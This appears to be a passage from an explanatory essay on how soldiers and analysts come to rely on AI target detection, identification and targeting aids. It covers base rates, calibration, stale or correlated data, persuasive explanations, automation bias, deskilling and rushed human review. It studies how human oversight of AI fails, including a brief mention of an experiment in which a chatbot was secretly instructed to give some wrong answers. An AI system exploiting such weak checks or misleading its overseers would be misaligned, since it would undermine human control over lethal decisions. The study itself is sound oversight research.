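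The uses in a track record also have to be independent. Three hundred correct boxes around the same four trucks, on the same range in the same afternoon light, are closer to four observations than to 300.

### When the record stops applying

Even a long and accurate record covers only the conditions in which the software was used. The formula assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones, and in war they often don't.

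When a unit that trained in dry grassland deploys to a snow-covered town, its software may give no sign that anything is wrong. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the same problem in medicine: a usually reliable system meets a case unlike its training data and makes a confident wrong prediction, which a busy doctor doesn't question. A gunner whose software has been right all month has the same reasons not to check when it shows a box marked with 0.9 confidence.

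The enemy may also change the cases on purpose. Targets on a test range appear more or less at random, but an opponent who has worked out which features the software looks for can hide them, or leave a decoy that shows them. Some of the cases the gunner then meets were chosen because the software gets them wrong. Three hundred uses without an error against an enemy who had never heard of the software put no limit on its error rate against one who has captured a copy. The old record could even help the enemy, because crews who have learned to trust an empty screen are easier to ambush.

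A software update can change a system without changing its name or screen. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses a 2026 experiment in which 60 people used an aid that was initially right either 75% or 90% of the time. Its reliability then stayed the same or dropped, unannounced, by 5 or 10 percentage points, and participants could report a fault. The paper estimates how large the drop had to be for half of them to report one. This threshold was lower the longer people had watched the aid, but it stayed higher when the aid had started at 90%.

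People needed a larger drop in accuracy before they spoke up when the aid had started out more accurate, even though a drop from a higher level is statistically easier to detect. Over 100 uses, a fall from 90% to 85% means 15 errors instead of the expected 10, and an unchanged aid would make at least that many only about 7% of the time. A fall from 75% to 70% means 30 errors instead of 25, which could easily be chance. The aid's good reputation seems to have made people more tolerant of its decline.

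After an update, the gunner should restart her count of error-free uses, at least until somebody has tested the new version against the old one. But she may not know there was an update. If her trust in the old version carries over to the new one, she will be slow to notice that the new one is worse.

### One bad drone among four

Soldiers increasingly have to judge several machines at once and decide whether one machine's failure is evidence about the others. In what researchers call the pull-down effect, an unreliable machine lowers trust in the reliable ones beside it.

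Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues looked for this effect in fighter pilots, as reported on the psychology news site PsyPost in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024). Thirteen experienced pilots, some of them retired, supervised four drones from a realistic cockpit simulator in each of six scenarios. They had to report odd behaviour and choose one drone to strike a ground target. In four scenarios, one of the drones made errors.

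The faulty drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the other three, but it did add to their mental workload. The researchers also gave some drones different names and suggested that they had different capabilities, to help the pilots tell them apart, but this had no detectable effect.

However, the study had only 13 pilots, so it could easily have missed a moderate pull-down effect, and Lyons told Dolan that the result needs replication. A newer experiment did find such an effect. In Jackson's (2026) master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, participants monitored two drones while also managing a collision-avoidance aid. They trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less when the other drone had low reliability.

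The difference may be due to the pilots' expertise, as Lyons and his colleagues suggest, or to the tasks. The pilots had to watch each drone for errors and pick the best one, which encouraged them to judge each drone separately, whereas someone managing several things may find it easier to hold one opinion about the whole system. Neither experiment varied both expertise and workload, so the question remains open.

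The pull-down effect isn't always a mistake, either. If one drone mislabels a tractor because the software all four drones share wasn't trained on that model, the other three will make the same error, and the operator should trust all four less. But if the drone mislabels it because mud has covered its camera, the other three are as reliable as before. The operator needs to know why the drone failed, and she can't learn that from a display that shows only the wrong label.

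### Late feedback and no feedback

Everything so far assumes that the operator learns whether the machine was right. The gunner usually does, because she can turn her sight and look. An officer who plans operations with AI advice may wait hours for a result that depends on a dozen decisions, and then has to work out which of them went wrong.

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval game. Their 26 participants, all video game players, commanded five aircraft for up to seven minutes at a time. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend their own carrier, and another how many to send against the enemy's. Participants made a decision every minute, and the consequences unfolded over the following minutes.

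Scores depended mainly on the timing of the defence. Players did best when they sent defenders out late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser favoured sending them immediately and together. After a bad game, players would have gained most by departing from that advice. Many instead kept the same defence and delayed their attack, although attack timing affected scores much less. Players also became more cautious overall after heavy losses, even though the better-scoring defence was riskier.

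Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame, with players correcting the wrong adviser's recommendations. The evidence for blame is indirect because it comes from what players changed. Parakh and Feigh acknowledge that a player who delays an attack may be keeping aircraft in reserve because he thinks he lost by having too few defenders. In that case, he has identified the right problem but chosen a poor remedy. Under either explanation, the changes players made after losing did little to help them win.

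Judging a program is harder in a headquarters than in the game. One program may find targets, another may rank them and a third may estimate the damage, and the staff may not hear about a failed strike until two days later. If they then distrust the program whose output they remember best, they may stop using a good one and keep the one that was wrong.

Operators often never learn whether the software was right. If a shell hits a fuel truck, the crew can see the fire from a kilometre away. If it hits an empty shed, they see only a damaged shed and may assume that the men the software reported were inside. When an analyst rejects a name on a list, probably nobody investigates whether the software was right about it. These errors don't enter the record, so a system can seem to improve just because its users have stopped visiting the places they hit.

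The rule of three still works here if the unit counts only the uses that somebody checked. Suppose a battery has fired on 300 targets that its software proposed, and nobody has reported an error. If ground troops later reached 20 of the sites and found what the software had identified, then n is 20, and the error rate could be as high as 14%. Even that figure holds only if the 20 sites were typical, which is doubtful if the troops went mostly to places where they could see smoke.

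## How does the quality of information change reliance?

Suppose ground troops reach another of the battery's 300 targets and find a wrecked grain lorry where the software had reported a rocket launcher. The battery now knows there was an error but not what caused it. The classifier may have mistaken the lorry for a launcher in a sharp, recent picture. It may instead have correctly recognised a launcher that drove away an hour before the shells landed, so the data were too old. Or the software may have stored a low confidence score and an old timestamp but shown the crew only a plain red symbol.

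A more accurate classifier would help only if the classifier misread the picture. The system needs a fresher source if the data were old, and a better display if it showed only a red symbol with no other detail. Crew members see only the symbol, so they can't easily tell these faults apart and will probably trust or blame the system as a whole.

### The same alert in two places

Even with fresh data and a clear display, the value of an alert depends on the base rate, the share of observed objects that are threats. Suppose a detector flags 95% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It scans 1,000 objects on a road far behind the lines, where 10 are hostile, and 1,000 at the front, where 500 are.

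| | Road (10 hostile) | Front (500 hostile) |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile objects flagged | 9.5 | 475 |
| Harmless objects flagged | 49.5 | 25 |
| All alerts | 59 | 500 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 16% | 95% |
| Hostile objects among those not flagged | 0.5 of 941 | 25 of 500 |

On the road, about five alerts in six are false. The detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless objects in both places, but the road has 990 harmless objects and only 10 hostile ones, so about 50 alerts there are false and at most 10 are correct.

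The calculation is simpler in odds:

odds after an alert = odds before it × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

For this detector the multiplier is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. On the road the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 19 to 99, a probability of 16%. At the front they rise from 1 to 1 to 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. The manufacturer can measure the multiplier on a test range, but the starting odds depend on the place, so somebody in the unit has to estimate them.

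So the gunner should treat an alert on the road as a reason to look again, while an alert at the front is close to an identification. A missing alert is more reassuring on the road, where about one unflagged object in 1,900 is hostile, than at the front, where one in 20 is. A crew that brings its habits from the front to the road will shoot at too many lorries, and a crew that goes from the road to the front will be too quick to assume that unflagged objects are safe.

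Soldiers get much of their sense of the base rate from briefings. *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of a Canadian defence research project (Bryant, 2009), describes an experiment in which 28 reservists patrolled a virtual village and judged whether each soldier they met was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. Before some blocks of trials, they read that there was a general threat. In those blocks they reported more hostile contacts, but did not correctly identify significantly more of the real ones, and misidentified marginally more friends and neutrals. Expecting more enemies is sensible if the warning is true, but if every briefing warns of attack, crews on a quiet road will add their own errors to the detector's.

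Human review is also less dependable when threats are rare. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of identity checks, participants judged 100 pairs of photographs, of which 10%, 50% or 90% were mismatched. According to the study's full title, security professionals "fail to detect low prevalence fake IDs". A soldier who has dismissed many false alerts in a row may well dismiss a real one too.

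### When "unknown" could mean anyone

The base rate matters even more for a device that recognises only friends. Bryant describes an IFF system for infantry, with a laser interrogator on the rifle and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet. A reply identifies a friend. If no reply comes, the result is "unknown", and the man in the sight may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. With invented numbers:

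| People in the area | Friends with failed transponders | "Unknown" results | Share who are enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 friends, 50 enemies | 5 | 55 | 91% |
| 50 friends, 50 enemies | 25 | 75 | 67% |
| 50 friends, 10 enemies, 40 civilians | 5 | 55 | 18% |

A "friend" result is reliable in all three rows, but an "unknown" result suggests an enemy strongly in the first row and weakly in the last. A single reliability figure for the device would not show this difference.

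Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested whether people use an identification aid better if they know how reliable it is. Their 24 participants did a simulated identification task with and without the aid. The aid's reliability varied, and the researchers told half the participants how reliable it was.

To measure reliance, they used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell friends from enemies (sensitivity) from how readily they shoot (response bias). The best response bias depends on the share of enemies and the cost of each error. A soldier looking at an "unknown" should shoot only if the man's appearance favours "enemy" over "friend" by at least this ratio:

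required ratio = (friends ÷ enemies among the unknowns) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy)

Suppose shooting a friend is 20 times as bad as sparing an enemy. In the first row of the table, the required ratio is 5/50 × 20 = 2, so the man must look twice as much like an enemy as like a friend. In the second row, it is 25/50 × 20 = 10. A soldier who shoots at a ratio of 2 in both cases relies too much on "unknown" in the second. One who waits for a ratio of 10 in both relies on it too little in the first. Calculating the required ratio let the experimenters compare each participant's response bias with the best one.

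Participants found it hard to estimate the aid's reliability. Bryant reports that those who knew the true figure trusted and relied on the aid more appropriately. People who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it, but the direct link between belief and reliance was weak. Bryant takes this to suggest that belief affects reliance through trust. That is plausible, but the sample is too small to settle it. If belief and trust correlated at 0.6 and trust and reliance at 0.5, and belief affected reliance only through trust, belief and reliance would correlate at 0.3. A study of 24 people would usually fail to detect a correlation that small.

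A follow-up experiment tested where to show the reliability information. One design, a graphic that degraded and dimmed as the aid became less reliable, made people better at telling friends from enemies. Showing reliability and identity in one display also led to more appropriate reliance than showing them separately, perhaps because a soldier aiming at someone won't look elsewhere for a second number.

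Armies may not have a reliability figure to show soldiers. Jamieson's laboratory at the University of Toronto has also studied automated target detection, which helps a soldier find and identify targets. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* reports that no such tool was ready for individual soldiers, so the researchers were testing people before the equipment existed. Even the manufacturer of a finished IFF device could not print one lasting figure on it for the reliability of an "unknown" reading, because the figure changes with the number of civilians in the street.

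### Ten seconds out of date

An accurate device can still mislead its user if its data are old. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, tested this with a handheld blue-force tracking map, which showed friendly soldiers as blue dots. Participants guarded a checkpoint in a simple video game and had to shoot enemies but not friends. They could tell the two apart by weapon, uniform, walk and whether the man was aiming his rifle.

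In a first experiment with 24 people, the live map and a rifle-mounted IFF device helped about equally. With either one, participants shot more of the enemies and fewer of the friends than without aid. In the second experiment, the map was delayed by ten seconds. Participants still shot over 90% of the enemies, but they shot significantly more friends than with the live map.

Telling participants about the delay made no detectable difference. A soldier who has been warned knows that the dot is in the wrong place, but not where it should be. A man walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 metres in ten seconds, so he could be anywhere within 15 metres of his dot. When a friend walked into view, his dot was still somewhere behind him, and participants may have taken the empty spot on the map as evidence that he was an enemy.

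The experiment is a weak test of warnings, because everyone did the unwarned block first and some had probably noticed the lag before the warning. The participants were also research staff, students and people recruited from local universities, rather than a sample of soldiers. Still, the result should worry an army that plans to deal with late data by adding a warning to the manual.

The age of data is the time since a person or sensor observed the object. A map that refreshes every second can still show an hour-old position, which will look live. Some facts also go out of date faster than others. A vehicle's position may be useless after a minute, while a building stays in place for decades. But a building's use can change without changing its outline, so an old record can look right and still be dangerously wrong, as with the outdated record behind the strike at Minab in Iran.

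The provenance of a piece of information is who or what observed it, when, and who passed it on. An operator needs it to work out which errors are likely. A position from a drone's camera may be wrong because the drone's own location was miscalculated, and a position from an informant may be wrong because he wanted a rival's house destroyed. Both appear on the map as the same red symbol. An Israeli targeting experiment examined the effect of source data on people's decisions.

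### What a confidence score means

A confidence score might seem to solve the problem by showing the operator how far to trust each output. It can do so only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the outputs are right. Engineers test this by grouping outputs by score and counting how many in each group are correct. An invented test of 1,000 boxes might give:

| Score | Boxes | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
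|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 400 | 80% | 10 points |
| 0.7 | 300 | 195 | 65% | 5 points |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 50% | none |

The average gap, weighted by the number of boxes, is 6.5 points. This average, called the expected calibration error, understates the gap among the high scores, which is the largest and occurs where a gunner is most likely to act without looking for herself.

A score calibrated in one place can also be wrong in another. If engineers calibrated the score at the front, where half the objects are hostile, an object that scores 0.95 there has a 95% chance of being hostile. On the road, where one object in 100 is hostile, an identical picture gets the same score, but the chance is about 16%, by the same arithmetic as before.

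Unfamiliar objects cause a worse problem. Most classifiers compute a raw score for every class they know and then convert the raw scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of a class = e^(its raw score) ÷ sum of e^(raw score) over all classes

If the classes are "tank", "truck" and "car", and a picture produces raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, the share for "tank" is 54.6 ÷ (54.6 + 2.7 + 1), or 94%. Raw scores of −6, −9 and −10 also give 94%, because only the differences between scores matter. A combine harvester may match all three classes badly, but if it matches "tank" a little less badly than the others, the gunner sees "tank, 0.94". The classifier has no class for things it never saw in training, so it divides the full 100% among the three classes it has.

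Training adds to the overconfidence. It usually keeps rewarding the network for raising the score of the correct class after the network has classified the picture correctly, so scores drift towards 0 and 1. Engineers can measure and correct the excess on pictures like those in the training set, but not on a kind of vehicle they have no pictures of. A warning that appears only at low confidence, like the one proposed for the submarine periscope, would not appear for the harvester.

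A single number also can't show whether evidence is conflicting or missing. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, notes that evidence about identity in combat is often sparse, and argues that software must convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to its user. The transferable belief model is a mathematical scheme that can assign belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them.

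Two aircraft can both appear on a display as "hostile, 0.5" for different reasons. Good evidence about the first points equally to "hostile" and "friendly", so the model gives each a belief of 0.5. Nobody has any evidence about the second, so the model gives a belief of 1 to the group "hostile or friendly" and nothing to either alone. If the display needs one number, the usual method splits the group's belief evenly, which also gives 0.5 for "hostile". The operator would want to know the difference, because another radar sweep could easily settle the second case but may not help with the first.

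Written summaries can hide just as much about the quality of information. NATO intelligence staffs traditionally grade a report with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. F6 means that neither can be judged. If a program summarizes an F6 report as "Building probably used as a command post", it removes the grade, which was the most useful part of the report, and the sentence reads as smoothly as one based on ten good sources.

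### Many reports from one origin

An analyst who distrusts a single report may look for others that agree with it, which works if the reports are independent. On the quiet road, one alert raised the chance of a real threat to 16%. If a second detector is just as accurate and makes its errors independently, its alert multiplies the odds by 19 again, to 361 to 99, and raises the chance to 78%.

If the second alert comes from the same picture, the same software will make the same mistake, so the multiplier is 1 and the chance stays at 16%. Copies of military information can be hard to spot because the information changes form as it is passed on. For example, a drone takes one photograph of a lorry. The classifier labels it "launcher", an analyst mentions a launcher in his daily report, a clerk enters the report in a database, and a targeting program finds the entry and raises the site's score.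 A planner now sees an image label, an analyst's report, a database record and a high score, all based on one photograph.

Reports can also overlap in part. If n measurements each have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is worth about as much as this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Five measurements with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Reports from two drones with the same software but different viewing angles may also be partly correlated. A tarpaulin that hides a lorry's wheels from one drone might not hide them from the other, but both networks learned from the same pictures and may make the same mistakes. An infrared camera and a radar usually fail for different reasons, so their agreement is stronger evidence, although a metal decoy with a heater inside could fool both.

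If a screen lists four agreeing sources without showing that they all rely on the same photograph, the planner may count that photograph as four separate pieces of evidence. The planner would then be too confident, even if the classifier were excellent and the summary had no factual errors.

### When explanations help, and when they only persuade

Designers often add explanations so that operators can see why the software gave its answer, but the results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, most published between 2023 and 2025. Interventions, including explanations, improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so they offer little guidance on trained crews.

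*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of presenting the same explanations. The 57 participants, who had some experience with AI but were not a military sample, reviewed alerts about cyber-attacks on drone networks after the event. One group saw only the software's verdict. A second group also had a dashboard with charts showing which features had pushed the verdict each way, what would have changed it, and how it responded when they altered a value. The third could get the same evidence by asking a chatbot, which answered in prose.

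Each participant judged 20 alerts, first alone and then with the software's help. The software was right on 14 and wrong on 6. The researchers included cases in which it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, so that nobody could succeed just by following the confidence score.

| Average result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
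| Switched to the software's answer when they were wrong and it was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and it was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final answers that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

The dashboard and chatbot explanations both improved accuracy, but somebody who accepted every verdict without reading anything would have scored 70%. The explanations mostly persuaded people to agree with software that was usually right. People who started with the right answer gave it up more often when they had an explanation, and most often with the chatbot. They also rated the chatbot slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90).

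The averages allow a rough estimate of how often participants accepted the AI's verdicts, assuming they could only accept or reject each one. They accepted about 93% of correct verdicts with either the dashboard or the chatbot, compared with 76% when they saw only the verdict. They accepted about 70% of wrong verdicts with either the dashboard or no explanation, and about 80% with the chatbot. This suggests that the dashboard did some good and little overall harm, while the chatbot also made bad advice more convincing.

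The difference between the dashboard and chatbot groups needs confirming. Nguyen and colleagues report tests across all three groups but none between those two alone, and the figures for keeping a right answer rest on at most six alerts per person. The researchers suggest that fluent prose makes uncertainty less noticeable and encourages people to accept an answer without inspecting the data. Their participants were reviewing past incidents, and a gunner under fire would have less time to inspect the data.

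Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can also reduce over-reliance. They argued that many earlier explanations had failed because they did little to make the answer easier to check. The periscope heatmap that marks the fishing boat's harpoon is easy to check, because an officer who looks at the harpoon can see at once that the boat hunts fish. This takes her less time than identifying the boat from scratch.

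Most operators can't check an explanation that cites the length of a data packet or the fourth-largest feature weight. They can only judge whether it sounds reasonable, and explanations for wrong answers can sound reasonable too. Similarly, an analyst can't check a chatbot's statement that a man is suspicious because of his contacts without seeing who the contacts are and how they were identified.

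Most explanations also describe only how the classifier got from its data to its answer, not whether the data is reliable. If the image is an hour old and the rocket launcher has since left the farmyard, a heatmap would still correctly mark the launch tubes in the image, and the crew would become more certain that the launcher was still there.

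## Why is it hard to check a system that sees faster than its operator?

A second look before the battery fired might have saved the grain lorry. The head of US Central Command has said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion piece in Stanford's student newspaper, Gupta (2026) quotes him and objects that a human signature is not the same as human control. Which of them is right depends on what the person deciding can find out between the alert and the decision.

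### The label comes first

When the gunner searches a tree line unaided, she looks for whatever is there. Once a box labelled "person" appears, she checks the dark patch inside it for a head and shoulders. Among leaves and shadows she may well find them, even if no one is there. While she looks, she isn't searching the rest of the trees.

Kahn and colleagues could ask their participants for an answer before showing them any advice. A gunner whose software detects a man before she does has no earlier answer of her own to compare with the software's label, and she can't forget the label once she has seen it.

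Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes pilots who shut down an engine because of a false alert, although they later said such an alert was not enough evidence for a shutdown. In simulated flights run by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots who explained their decisions tended to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but that were not there. A gunner might likewise sincerely report a rifle that nobody was carrying, so her account of a wrong shot is poor evidence that she checked.

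In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who know about it and follow the machine anyway. Making the evidence easier to find may help the first group but will do little for the second, who already have it and give the machine more authority than the evidence.

Skitka tested 80 students on a simple flight simulation. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, and half had only the instruments. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation, and students followed the aid 3.92 times on average.

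The instruments were on the same screen as the aid, and the researchers had told the students that the instruments were always right and the aid was not. The students underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, so a briefing on its error rate would probably have changed little. They were novices, and a joystick task took up most of their attention, but a gunner in a moving vehicle is also busy.

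### Watching for a rare mistake

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, explains why monitoring is harder than it sounds. It cites research by Mackworth showing that even a highly motivated person can't watch something effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

A good detection system leaves its operator watching for rare mistakes. Suppose it labels 60 objects an hour and gets one in 1,000 wrong. The operator will see a wrong label about once every 17 hours. If engineers halve the error rate, she will wait about 33 hours for each mistake and will probably be less ready for it.

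Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to watch for rare faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them write a log, but she remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, an analyst whose targeting program requires a tick beside "reviewed" can tick the box without checking the program's output.

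Warning people about automation bias solves only part of the problem. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. That makes sense, because a gunner can learn to be suspicious of a box on her screen, but when the screen is empty, nothing prompts her to be suspicious.

### Crews that talk less

A vehicle has a crew, so a second person might catch what the gunner misses. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared flight crews using electronic or paper checklists during a simulated engine shutdown. As Jovchevski and colleagues describe the result, 75% of pilots with an automated checklist followed its incorrect instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire, compared with 25% who made the same mistake with a paper checklist.

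Crews with the automated cues also talked less to one another before deciding, according to an article for the Modern War Institute by Michael Hay, an army research psychologist. Talking is often the only way one pilot learns that the other has seen a different reading. If the gunner announces "rifleman, left of the barn" and the commander sees the same words on his own screen, he has less reason to ask what she actually saw.

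Computers may not be the only cause. Mosier and colleagues suggest that crews also gather less information when they carry out the steps from memory. The danger may come from any procedure that lets people act without looking at the engine.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events the aid had not flagged and to follow its wrong directives. A commander who reads the same label as the gunner is not an independent check, and each may assume the other has looked.

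### What a 30-second limit changes

Checking takes time even when people want to do it. Gupta cites a Wharton School experiment in which a 30-second limit "roughly tripled the odds" that people would surrender to a faulty AI instead of overriding it, though the experiment's results are more complicated than that.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 485 people reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. A randomly chosen 228 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had no time limit.

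| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct on puzzles with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Followed the chatbot when they consulted it and it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed the chatbot when they consulted it and it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit made people less accurate but didn't make them follow wrong advice more often. The tripled odds come from a separate analysis of three pooled studies, which compares people who followed wrong advice with people who rejected it and then found the right answer. Under the time limit, the share who followed it rose only from about 76% to 80%, while the share who rejected it and answered correctly fell from about 18% to 6%, so the first group went from about four times the size of the second to about 13 times. The estimate of tripled odds is also very imprecise,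 with a 95% confidence interval from almost no effect (1.03) to a nearly tenfold increase (9.88).

In this experiment, the deadline mainly left people too little time to work out the right answer. A gunner in a hurry may suspect that a box is wrong without knowing what is in the trees. But reasoning puzzles are very different from threat detection, and she will often have much less than 30 seconds.

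People can't rely on feeling unsure as a signal to check. In Shaw and Nave's third study, participants were more confident when the chatbot was available (82%, against 78% without it), and their confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong. Paying them for correct answers and immediately telling them whether each answer was right raised the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Soldiers have stronger incentives than a 20-cent bonus, but an artillery crew doesn't get that feedback if nobody visits its targets.

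Jovchevski and colleagues don't count an error as automation bias if the operator had no reasonable chance to verify the output. If a reviewer had ten seconds per target, the problem is the commander's decision to allow so little time.

### Skills that fade with disuse

The gunner can overrule the software only if she can still find and identify people without it. Bainbridge notes that physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them, and that people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they rarely need it. After years of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may therefore be inexperienced. Bainbridge adds that a person usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

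A unit may not notice for years that its soldiers are losing the skills needed to check the system. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. A gunner who learned to search tree lines before her unit had the software may catch many of its errors. Her successor, who has used the software since basic training, may never have learned to search without it, and the unit could mistake the first gunner's success for proof that having a gunner check the software works.

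Doctors may face the same problem. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues as evidence that endoscopists who repeatedly defer to AI can perform worse without it. An observational study can't rule out other causes as firmly as an experiment could.

Operators also lose track of the current situation. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A gunner who has been searching by eye knows which windows she has already looked at and which door has just opened. If she has been waiting for the software's boxes and the software fails, she has to learn this during the fight.

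Bainbridge calls monitoring such a computer an impossible task, even for a skilled operator. Her employer installed it because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, so she can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. She can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if her employer thought human judgement was inadequate for the job, it is hard to see why hers should determine which decisions to accept. Bainbridge points out that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods, and work at a speed, that the person can follow. An army that wants such checks may therefore have to accept a slower system.

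### When the operator and the machine disagree

An operator can still be useful when she is less accurate than the machine. Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time and she is right 75% of the time, whether the object is hostile or harmless. Their errors are independent, and half of all objects are hostile. For 400 objects, 200 of them hostile, the results are:

| Machine's label | Operator's judgement | Hostile objects | Harmless objects | Share hostile |
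|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Hostile | 135 | 5 | 96% |
| Hostile | Not hostile | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| Not hostile | Hostile | 15 | 45 | 25% |
| Not hostile | Not hostile | 5 | 135 | 4% |

The operator and the machine disagree about 120 objects, and the machine is right about 90 of them. If the only aim were to be right as often as possible, she should accept the machine's answer whenever they disagree.

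But the two possible mistakes may not be equally bad. Suppose a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed threat, and let p be the probability that the object is hostile. Holding fire risks a loss of p × 1, and firing risks a loss of (1 − p) × 9. Firing is the better choice only if

p > 9 × (1 − p), which means p > 0.9

When the machine's label is "hostile", the probability that the label is correct is exactly 90%, which is not enough to justify firing. If the operator agrees with the label, the probability rises to about 96%, so she should fire. If she disagrees, it falls to 75%, so she should hold fire even though the machine is probably right.

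If the operator copies the machine, her agreement adds no information. A commander who sees two "hostile" judgements may believe he has the 96% certainty that independent judgements would give, when he has only 90%. If she copies at random in half the cases and judges for herself in the rest, agreement gives about 93% certainty. She then objects to an average of 7.5 of the machine's 20 false alarms, instead of the 15 she would object to if she always judged for herself.

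Loss of skill has a similar effect. If disuse lowers the operator's own accuracy from 75% to 60%, the system is again right about 93% of the time when she agrees with it. At 50%, her agreement is no more informative than a coin toss. Her agreement is also weaker evidence if she and the system tend to make the same mistakes, such as taking a lorry under a tarpaulin for a launcher.

All these figures assume that half the objects are hostile. On the quiet road, only one in 100 is, so if this machine and this operator both judged an object hostile, there would be only a 21% chance that it was.

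### Fourteen minutes each

The calculation assumes that the operator makes her own judgement, but a headquarters may not give her time to. Suppose a targeting program produces 1,000 nominations in 24 hours and ten people divide the review equally. Each reviewer has 1,440 minutes for 100 nominations, or 14.4 minutes for each one if nobody sleeps, eats or talks to a colleague. If each reviewer works 12 hours, that falls to 7.2 minutes.

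In that time a reviewer might open the image, check its date and read a summary of the records. She probably couldn't get a new drone picture or discover that four agreeing reports all came from one photograph. If a proper check takes half an hour, ten reviewers working 12 hours each can check 240 of the day's 1,000 nominations. The other 760 have to wait or be approved without a proper check. Checking all 1,000 would take 42 reviewers.

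Nominations also arrive unevenly. If 500 come in over four hours and five reviewers are on duty, they have an average of 2.4 minutes for each nomination. The pace of the American strikes on Iran in 2026 has made this a practical worry.

Reviewers could spend less time on easy cases. If they gave 900 nominations two minutes each, they would have 54 minutes for each of the remaining 100. This works only if somebody can tell which 100 are hard. If reviewers sorted cases by the program's confidence score, which is the obvious method, a combine harvester labelled "tank, 0.94" would get only a two-minute review.

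Paperwork can also influence a reviewer's decision. If approving a target takes one click and rejecting it takes a ten-minute written justification, a reviewer who is running late has a reason to approve. Headquarters could then report that humans reviewed every target and almost always agreed with the program, even if some reviewers approved targets to save time.

### When a human check makes things worse

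A human check can lower accuracy under some conditions. Bainbridge, despite her doubts about automation, wrote that failures which develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She also cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

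Skitka's students missed many of the events the aid failed to announce, but they still responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events with the aid, compared with 83.7 without it. Counting only the cases where the aid failed would therefore understate its value.

Time pressure can strengthen the case for following a machine. Shaw and Nave's participants who had 30 seconds and used the chatbot at least twice answered 71% of puzzles correctly when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. People without it got 33% right. Using the chatbot therefore improves accuracy if it is right on more than about 35% of puzzles. With no time limit, that threshold rises to about 44%, because people do better by themselves. The comparison is rough, since these participants chose to use the chatbot, but it suggests that a hurried operator may be wise to accept advice she ought to question when she has more time.

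The best rule depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, as the example of the 400 objects shows. In the last three columns, the less serious mistake counts as 1.

| Rule for firing | Harmless objects hit | Threats missed | Total cost if a wrongful strike is 9 times as bad | Total cost if both are equally bad | Total cost if a missed threat is 9 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the machine | 20 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 200 |
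| Follow the operator | 50 | 50 | 500 | 100 | 500 |
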